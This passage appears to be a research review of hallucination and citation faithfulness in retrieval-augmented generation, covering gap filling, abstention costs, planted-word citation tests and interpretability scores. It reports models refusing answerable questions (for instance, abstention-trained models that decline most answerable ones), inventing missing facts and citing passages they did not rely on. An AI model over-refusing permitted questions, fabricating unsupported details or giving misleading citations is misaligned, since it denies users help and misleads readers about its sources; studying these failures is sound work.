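Models can also respond to a gap by denying that the thing asked about exists. One *Minecraft* question asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper, which wasn't in the game when the wiki copy was made. Gemma 4 31B said that the context lacked the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. The correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and don't count it as abstention, since the model treated the item's absence from old documents as proof that it didn't exist.

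### When the text covers only part of the question

Most of these tests give one verdict per question, so they can't show when a model answers one part properly and invents another. In a small pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored the parts separately. Each question had three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the applicant needs and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material covered one, two or all three. Some versions included a trap. In one, the material stated that visa holders must pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but not what the surcharge covers, so a model could easily conclude that care is free once it is paid.

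Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 30 cases five times with the material alone. They then answered each case five more times with an added instruction to use only the material and to say when it didn't cover part of what was asked. Two Claude models judged the answers.

| Measure | Judge | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
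|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts filled | Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

According to both judges, the instruction nearly eliminated gap filling in both models, so the high rates without it reflect their default behavior rather than an inability to abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found the same with three small models, which answered at most 1% of the time when the passages lacked the answer and the prompt had a rule for abstaining. Even without that rule, Llama 3.1 8B answered under 4% of such questions, whereas in the pilot it filled 90% of uncovered parts. But Setiawan's basic prompt already restricted the model to the passages, and every reply had to begin with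 a choice between "answer" and "abstain".

Instructions don't always work, as Google's product shows. They also don't help when a passage is wrong. Setiawan replaced the correct name in a passage with a false one, and the models answered 41.6% of the time under the abstention rule, usually with the false name. The rule is to check whether the text contains an answer, and the altered text contained one.

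In the pilot, most of the errors that remained after the instruction overstated points that the retrieved text covered. For example, the text gave 6.5 as the score that most programmes require, and the answer gave it as the score needed. The two judges disagreed most about these overstatements, and Mohammadi, who labelled samples by hand, also found them the hardest to judge. The exact rates of overstatement are therefore much less certain than the drop in gap filling.

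RAGAs, the method that reports the share of supported claims, can count "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim because the reference text contains no such statement. Mohammadi tried it on 20 answers and it gave none of them full marks, though five had no faults. A developer who relied on it could conclude that a model had become less faithful when in fact it had started to say that information was missing.

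Mohammadi's pilot is the closest to a study of how models fill gaps when the retrieved text is incomplete, but it labels parts of questions and doesn't mark the words that fill the gaps. No published study appears to mark those words at scale. Niu and colleagues marked unsupported words in RAGTruth but didn't record whether the passages were sufficient to answer the questions. Someone could add those labels to the question-answering set and compare the number of baseless spans in answers based on sufficient and insufficient passages.

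### Overridden or inadequate evidence

A model may also ignore evidence that it has, which would call for a different remedy from better search. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, conclude that this happens far more often than failed retrieval. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones, called facets, and retrieved five passages for each. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B then answered every facet in three ways:

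- from the passages only, replying "NO_ANSWER" if these did not clearly support an answer;
- from the passages and general knowledge together;
- from memory, with no passages.

Comparing the three answers gave each facet a label. "Helpful" (38.1%) means the model failed from memory but succeeded from the passages. "Robust" (19.0%) means all three answers were correct and consistent. "Misalignment" (7.5%) means the passages were on topic but contradicted the answer or failed to support it.

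The main finding is that the researchers classed more facets as "overridden" (28.4%), meaning that the model ignored relevant evidence and relied on memory, than as retrieval failures (7.0%). On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, the shares were 42.3% and 5.8%.

But the test for "overridden" doesn't establish that the evidence was adequate. A facet gets this label if the passages look relevant, the model fails when restricted to them, and it succeeds when it can use memory. One would expect the same results if the passages lacked the answer, because a model that followed its instructions perfectly would reply "NO_ANSWER" when restricted to the passages and answer correctly from memory under the other prompts.

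The paper's example fits this reading. The question asks which Oklahoma football player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. For the facet about whether Billy Vessels won the trophy, the best passage had a similarity score of 0.77, which the researchers describe as strong retrieval. The model replied "NO_ANSWER" when answering from the passages and "yes" when answering from memory. The stated reason for the "overridden" label is that the retrieved evidence was "insufficient to fully support" the answer, but in that case the evidence gave the model no answer to override.

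The results by model point the same way.

| Model | Medical: failure | Medical: overridden | Medical: sum | HotpotQA: failure | HotpotQA: overridden | HotpotQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% | 12.5% | 33.1% | 14.7% | 32.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2% | 34.4% | 34.6% | 2.8% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% | 49.1% |

All three models worked from the same facets, and the retriever didn't depend on the model, so the true rate of retrieval failure should be the same for all of them. On the medical questions, however, the measured rate ranges from 0.1% to 20.6%. The sum of the two labels varies much less. One explanation is that the passages were inadequate for roughly a third of the medical facets, and the label depended on how each model responded to that. The totals can't prove this, since the models may have failed on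 different facets.

Some of the "overridden" facets may also come from excessive caution, where a model declined although the passages were sufficient, and others could be real overrides. Separating the two would require judging whether each set of passages was sufficient, as Joren and colleagues did. Until someone does this, the share of medical facets with inadequate evidence could be anywhere from about 7% to about 35%, even leaving the misaligned ones aside. The clearest evidence of an override would be a model that answers correctly from the passages alone, then gives a different, unsupported answer once it may use memory. The definition of "overridden" excludes these cases because it requires the passages-only answer to fail.

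### Whether models reason their way past a gap

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and several studies have found steps that point out missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning traces often express uncertainty about unanswerable questions, but that the models then give a definite answer. The models often invented the missing context. Models trained to reason were also worse at abstaining than the versions they were built from.

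*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes models that internally detect that a question is unanswerable but don't act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that a model may return to the missing premise several times, try different guesses at it and finally adopt one. The paper proposes making the model decide whether the question is answerable before it starts on a solution, and stop if it isn't. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to pause and ask for the missing information. They attribute the problem to models failing to detect that a premise is missing, rather than to a lack of reasoning ability.

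These results support the claim that models sometimes notice a gap and answer regardless. They give much weaker support to the claim that models rationalise, meaning that they use internal knowledge to justify going beyond their documents. Much of this work uses problems with a missing condition, such as a mathematics problem without one of its numbers. The model has no source for the missing value and has to make it up. In a RAG system, the missing fact may be one that the model learned in training, and a trace might then contain a step like "the text doesn't give Holm's birth year, but it was 1931". None of these studies counts such steps or links them to marked spans in the answer.

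The copper armour reply is the nearest case. Qwen3 32B had retrieved passages and answered that the item must be worth nothing because it wasn't recognised. But that reason could have come from the list of armours in the passages rather than from memory. Thakur and colleagues also found that, without retrieval, switching on reasoning lowered correct abstention for 8 of 13 models, often because a model that had admitted it didn't know now denied the question's premise. With retrieval, the effect varied by model.

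There is direct evidence that models fill gaps in the retrieved text. Rationalising remains a reasonable hypothesis about how some of this happens. Testing it would require reasoning traces from questions with known gaps, and the test would have to allow for the fact that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Correct answers without a source

Someone who asks when Holm was born may not care whether the year came from the documents, so a refusal seems unhelpful if the model can supply the correct year. Results from Elchafei and colleagues support this view. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini's answers scored 0.411 for word overlap with the correct answer when it could use only the passages, and 0.609 when it could add general knowledge. However, about 30% of questions got a worse answer with the looser prompt, and a wrong answer scores no lower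 than a refusal.

Do Rosario and colleagues use a score that does. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above k/(k + 1). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

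The three products were right in 61% of their answers to the missing-answer questions. At that rate, filling gaps is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for a pub quiz but not for the dose of a medicine. The chance of being right also varies widely between models. On Google's hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, it was 60% for GPT-4o and 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

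These tests used public facts, which models have often seen in training. A model is unlikely to have learned what is in a company's contracts or a patient's notes. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that products that rarely decline to answer will give invented answers in such settings, though they didn't test this. The *Minecraft* questions are closer to these settings, since most of the models had no chance to learn the new features. Even with retrieval, the models' answers failed to acknowledge the missing information 43.6% of the time on average.

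Even when the model fills in a correct fact, a reader who sees Holm's birth year and her appointment in one sentence can't tell which came from the documents. A model could largely avoid this by writing that the documents don't give the year and that, from general knowledge, it was 1931. The year would still count as unsupported under the strict standard, as any hedged claim does under Mohammadi's scoring, so such answers need a separate label.

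### What abstention costs

Setiawan tested the effect of adding a rule to the prompt that told models to abstain if the context was insufficient. When the passages contained the answer, the three models answered 91.7% of questions under the basic prompt and 79.3% with the added rule. They withdrew 378 answers, of which about 173 had been correct and 205 wrong. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

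Stricter checks lose many more correct answers. In one, the models answered once from the passages and once from memory, and abstained if the two answers disagreed and they were confident in the one from memory. This reduced how often they answered when the passages were misleading, from 41.6% to 13.3%. But it also discarded half of the correct answers they had given from good passages. A RAG system is most useful when the documents differ from what the model remembers, and those are the cases where this check can make it abstain.

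Avoiding unsupported answers can lead both products and general models to decline questions they could answer. CustomGPT.ai's product rarely filled gaps in the retrieved text, but it answered 86.6% of all questions correctly, ten points below Google's. The two were about equally accurate when they answered, so the difference arose mainly because CustomGPT.ai's product declined more often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information.

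Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that its developers had trained this way. It abstained on 89.3% of the questions that the retrieved text could not answer, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that run their own searches, reports that a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Training can also make a model abstain less often. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to write "I don't know" for a fifth of its examples, all with insufficient context, and its abstention rate on one question set fell from 11.8% to 2.2%.

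Chen and colleagues suggest why such training is unreliable. If it rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, the model learns which questions it can answer, whatever passages it has, but doesn't learn to judge the passages.

Joren and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and added a separate program that decides whether to show the model's answer. The program combines a label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. This raised the share of correct answers among those shown by 2% to 10%, and developers can adjust the threshold for showing an answer to suit their application. Blocking every answer where the context was insufficient would have been simpler, but it would also have removed many correct answers.

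When a question has several parts, a model can answer only the parts that the retrieved text covers, which avoids much of the loss from refusing the whole question. In Mohammadi's pilot, by the first judge's verdicts, the instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 filled none of the gaps and still answered every part that the material covered. Llama 3.1 8B, with the same instruction, withheld 7% of the covered parts. The material was short and each part stood alone, so a search that returns long, overlapping passages would be a harder test.

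## Whether the cited passage produced the answer

A model can answer from internal knowledge even when the retrieved text contains the answer. If it then cites a passage that contains the same answer, the response has no unsupported span, and a reader can't tell from the response that the model never used the passage.

### Support and reliance

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a document that agreed, which is called post-rationalisation. The answer and citation are the same either way, so an annotator would mark nothing as unsupported.

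Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. Error rates based on spans or claims measure only support. These rates can also be high when a model relies on its passages but misreads them.

If the document names Berlin, it is evidence for that answer however the model found it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That goes too far, because someone wrote the passage independently of the model. It can still matter whether the model used the passage, because a model that looks for passages that agree with its answer may pass over one that disagrees. It may also keep giving an old answer after the documents change, which defeats one of the main purposes of RAG.

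The definition of faithfulness suggests two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues ran the test with irrelevant text on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. It has four steps:

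1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, and append it to another document. "Emperor penguin" is a typical statement.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

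| Document that received the words | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model repeated the old statement in only 63% to 70% of the reruns. The 12% figure is based only on those reruns (116 citations in 936 reruns, out of 1,344 attempted).

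Wallat and colleagues' test measures how often planted words lead to a citation, and ordinary documents contain no planted words. Their result, which they summarise as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, is therefore not the share of post-rationalised citations in ordinary answers.

It is also unclear whether the test detects post-rationalisation. A model that answered from memory and then searched for matching words would cite the altered document. But the original passage remains available throughout, and a model that took its answer from there and then chose its citation by matching words would cite the altered document too. The test can't distinguish between the two. The document also usually had to be on the right subject, since the model cited random documents containing the statement only 12% of the time.

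Command R+ also only partly fits the description "answer first, citation later". It predicts which documents it should cite before it drafts the answer, and adds the individual citations afterwards. Wallat and colleagues present widespread post-rationalisation as a conjecture. Their test assumes that the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and they note that checking this would require looking inside the model.

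### The test with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

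An altered document might attract a citation even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without them and subtracted its rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

The control rate for a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited must be zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model always gave the same output for the same prompt. The control rate was 0.2% for passages swapped in from other questions.

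The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another statement. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the model had already cited. The model citing these passages in 79% to 90% of cases after the planting is therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gives attributable rates of 11% to 20%.

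The main results come from retrieved passages that the model had not cited.

| Question set | Source of passages | Claims whose citation followed the words | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| RAGTruth question answering | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

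Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits the results for Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven for QAMPARI and about one in eight for the three sets combined. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, where the answers are longer and the passages come from the open web.

The control doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%, because it subtracts nothing from them. The two studies used different models, prompts and planted words. They also counted differently, since Khan and Bhuyan included reruns in which the planted words didn't reappear in the answer. Excluding those reruns might raise the 14.0% to around 20%, which would still leave most of the gap.

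"Unfaithful" is also a stronger word than the test can support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words are in the passage, so a model told to answer only from its passages may cite it to follow that instruction. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the citation. The test does show that a few copied words can lead a model to cite one passage over another that fully supports the claim. But a model may move its citation after using the original passage, or leave it in place after answering from memory. The share of citations that a model didn't rely on could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

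### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained these from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. If this training also taught the agents to cite what they use, planted words should move their citations less often than the original model's.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
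|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth question answering | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved detectably. R-Search did worse on all four sets, though only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

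The reward compares the final answer with a reference answer, and R-Search earns additional credit for steps in its search. Wrong citations don't lower the reward, so the agents have no incentive to cite more accurately. However, the result may not hold when the agents can search freely, because they had learned to run their own searches and here they all received the same five passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

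Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty to the reward whenever a citation follows planted words. This would probably make citations harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model rely on the passages it cites. The model could still answer from memory, then avoid the penalty by matching whole sentences to passages more carefully.

### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested reliance more directly in November 2026. They found a value, typically a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, then asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and memory if it repeated the original. They set aside most answers that gave both values or neither.

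| Model | Answers from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, and Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. But 140 of the 14B model's answers gave the changed value from the passage along with a different value from memory and a comment that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages. If they were excluded, the 14B model's rate of answering from memory would be 56 of 280, or 20%, which is higher than Llama's.

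People also found these answers hard to classify. Three annotators judged 120 of the 14B model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label attributed the answer to the passages, while the annotators attributed it to the model's memory. In most of those, the answer followed the passage but also objected to it.

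The 14B model also answered from memory more often when the change was larger. It did so 8.5% of the time when the researchers moved a year by two to five years, 13.3% for changes of 18 to 40 years, and 17.6% for changes of 120 to 200 years. Part of the effect may therefore be a reasonable response to dates that the edits made implausible.

The test shows which source the model follows when the passages and its memory disagree. In ordinary use they often agree, and both may make the same word more likely, so the answer may not come from just one of them.

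The experiment also shows why span rates can't measure whether a model relied on the passages. When the model repeats the old year, an annotator would mark it as contradicted by the edited passages but supported by the original ones. Citations don't measure reliance either, because the four models larger than 1.5B attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the values they gave from memory, about as often as they did for values taken from the passages.

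Abbas and colleagues then tried an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text supports another. With Qwen2.5 7B, the entailment model was given the cited passage and rated a claim from memory as less well supported than a claim from the passages in only 53% of cases, where chance is 50%. Abbas and colleagues argue that this happens because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer.

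That explanation doesn't fit their experiment, because they had removed the old value from every passage. None of the 35 passages cited for remembered values contained the value, compared with 96.5% of those cited for other values. Searching each passage for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result shows that the entailment model misses changed dates. The word-hiding detector of Yamada and Arase has the same weakness. The explanation does hold for unedited passages, because a supported answer from memory can have exactly the same text and citation as one from the passage.

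Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the passages worked better, averaging 79% on the same scale. But Abbas and colleagues conclude that this measures what information the model had, rather than what it used.

### How a model decides to cite

To see what drives a citation, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B as it answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. For each run they measured D, how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence. The effect of a patch is

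(D with the patch − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Early layers of the model seem to mark a name that occurs in both the document and the question. Patching the internal state at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was worded the same in both runs. The state at the answer word mattered less than van Dort and Heuss expected. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering and depends heavily on matching names.

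They also found that strengthening these components by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on the correctness of its answers. Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. This shows that citations can change while the answer stays the same.

This supports the idea that the planting test works by word matching, but it doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The experiment also covers only one model and very simple questions. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, the model cited exactly the right documents in 0.1% of cases, and strengthening the same components raised this only to 2.4%.

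### Scores for reading and remembering

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how much a model draws on the retrieved passages and how much on knowledge from training. In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text. A feed-forward layer then transforms the result, a step researchers often associate with knowledge from training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) score each of these contributions.

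The external context score starts with the tenth of the retrieved tokens that a head attends to most. Let e be the average of their internal vectors in the model's last layer, and x the vector of the token the model is writing. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The researchers convert the model's internal state just before and just after the layer into probabilities for the next token, p and q, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

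P = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

P is zero if the layer changes nothing. Averaging each score over all the tokens gives a score for the whole answer.

In Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score when the answer contained no marked errors. Later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores when the answer contained marked errors. ReDeEP adds the weighted knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts the weighted context scores of selected heads. An answer with marked errors scored higher than one without them about 75% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 82% for Llama 2 13B.

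Both scores correlate with errors, but neither directly measures what the model used. The context score is high when the new token is close in meaning to the text the head attends to. A correct answer from memory may well be close in meaning to that text too, so the score can't reliably detect post-rationalisation.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, point out that Sun and colleagues never checked whether their scores track actual use. For the passages, they replace the retrieved documents with random ones and measure how much the probabilities for the next token change. If P(u) and Q(u) are the probabilities of token u with the real and the random documents, the score is

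Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

where the sums run over all pairs of tokens u and v, and k is higher for tokens with similar meanings. Replacing a word with a near-synonym therefore counts for less than replacing it with something unrelated. For memory, LUMINA measures how late in its layers the model settles on the next word, on the theory that late changes reflect added knowledge.

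Both scores passed the checks that Yeh, Li and Mallick set. For example, the context score was higher with documents than without, and the memory score was higher without them. These checks compare averages over more than 65,000 tokens, so they don't show that the score for any one word is right. One check also depends on the assumption that writing a business overview takes more internal knowledge than summarising an article.

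On RAGTruth, LUMINA beat ReDeEP for three of the four models tested, by one to five percentage points. The gap was much larger on a second dataset, HalluRAG, where LUMINA ranked a faulty answer as worse than a faultless one 92% to 99% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, a much simpler measure of the model's uncertainty reached 91% on HalluRAG, almost the same as LUMINA.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* reports better results on RAGTruth, with 84% for Llama 2 7B and 90% for Llama 2 13B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that isn't in the text, and one in Llama 3.2 1B responds to unsupported or swapped names.

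Both LUMINA and the autoencoder method can also use one model to check another model's answers. With LUMINA, Llama 2 7B checked Llama 3 8B's answers about as well as Llama 3 8B checked its own. This is useful for finding errors, but the checking model's internal state can't show how a different model reached its answer, so these scores must at least partly detect a mismatch between the answer and the passages.

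### Changing the model's internal state

Changing a component can test whether it causes errors or only accompanies them. Sun and colleagues disturbed the attention heads that tend to copy text and amplified the feed-forward layers they had linked to errors. Both changes lowered the probability the model assigned to correct answers more than the same changes to other components did. Correct answers therefore depend on these components, but this doesn't establish that the components cause errors in practice, because damaging any useful part of the model would also make correct answers less likely.

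Their second intervention comes closer to testing the cause. When the error score rose above a threshold while the model was generating an answer, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers. GPT-4o judged the adjusted answers more truthful in 155 to 170 of 450 comparisons, depending on the model, and the original answers more truthful in 97 to 112. The rest were ties. The adjustment seems to help, but it changes the model's use of the passage and its use of stored knowledge together, so the result can't show which change mattered.

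The autoencoder study set the feature for unsupported numbers and times to different values just before the model would write a number or time. The source text contained no age or release date.

| Text so far | Feature at −20 | Feature at 0 | Feature at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at the age of" | 30 | 25 | "an unspecified age" |
| "scheduled to be released in" | 2016 | "the future" | "an unspecified time frame" |

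The feature is usually active before an invented number, but when it was strengthened, the model left the number out. The feature therefore looks more like a warning sign of invention than a cause of it, although this rests on only a few examples.

The researchers also edited the source text without changing the answer. In one case, a model had written that eligibility for a military medal began on 1 January 2021, although the article gave no year. A related feature was strongly active at the date. The feature became much less active when they added "2021" to the article but stayed strongly active when they added "2023", so it responds to a mismatch between the answer and the article rather than to years in general.

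### Whether memory is to blame

Sun and colleagues conclude that errors occur when feed-forward layers add too much from memory and the model loses information that its attention heads had found. One of their examples is RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, in which Llama 2 70B gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures. They say the range in the model's memory was 24 to 32 weeks. But the passage gives 20 to 32 weeks for 3D scans in general, so a mix-up between two ranges in the passage explains the answer better than memory does. In their other example, the figure in memory was 1,731 grams of lunar samples, but the model correctly gave the passage's figure of 1,935.3, so a conflict with memory needn't cause an error.

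In *FACTUM* (January 2026), Dassen, Kotula and colleagues argue that over-reliance on memory only partly explains wrong citations. They had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents. A larger model then judged whether each cited document supported the sentence citing it. It rejected 93 of the 3B model's 301 citations and 107 of the 8B model's 572.

At each citation number, Dassen and colleagues measured how far the feed-forward layer moved the model's internal state:

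force = ‖state after the layer − state before it‖

In both models, correct citations had more force behind them than wrong ones, the opposite of what one would expect if memory were the main cause of wrong citations. Dassen and colleagues suggest that internal knowledge helps the model confirm what it reads, and that errors arise when reading and recall are poorly coordinated.

This doesn't directly contradict ReDeEP. Sun and colleagues scored every word of an answer, while Dassen and colleagues scored only the citation number, where the model has to choose a source rather than recall a fact. The two knowledge scores also measure different things, since a layer can change the internal state a lot without changing the next word much. When Dassen and colleagues applied ReDeEP's scores to their citations, the scores separated wrong citations from correct ones only 54% to 67% of the time, compared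 with 74% for their own best detector.

The *FACTUM* results are also correlations, because Dassen and colleagues didn't alter the models' internal states. They labelled a citation correct if the document supported the answer, so a post-rationalised citation can count as correct. A model that drew the answer from its weights and then found a matching document might show the pattern they report, with strong activity in the feed-forward layers and a correct citation. They reply that correct citations also need close alignment with the source text, but that alignment was clear only in the 3B model and inconsistent in the 8B one.

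Labels showing whether each answer relied on the documents or on the model's memory would help to settle this. One could get them by editing a fact in the documents, as Abbas and colleagues did, and recording which citations accompany the edited value and which accompany the remembered one. Higher feed-forward force for remembered values would suggest reliance on memory, even though higher force also accompanies correct citations.
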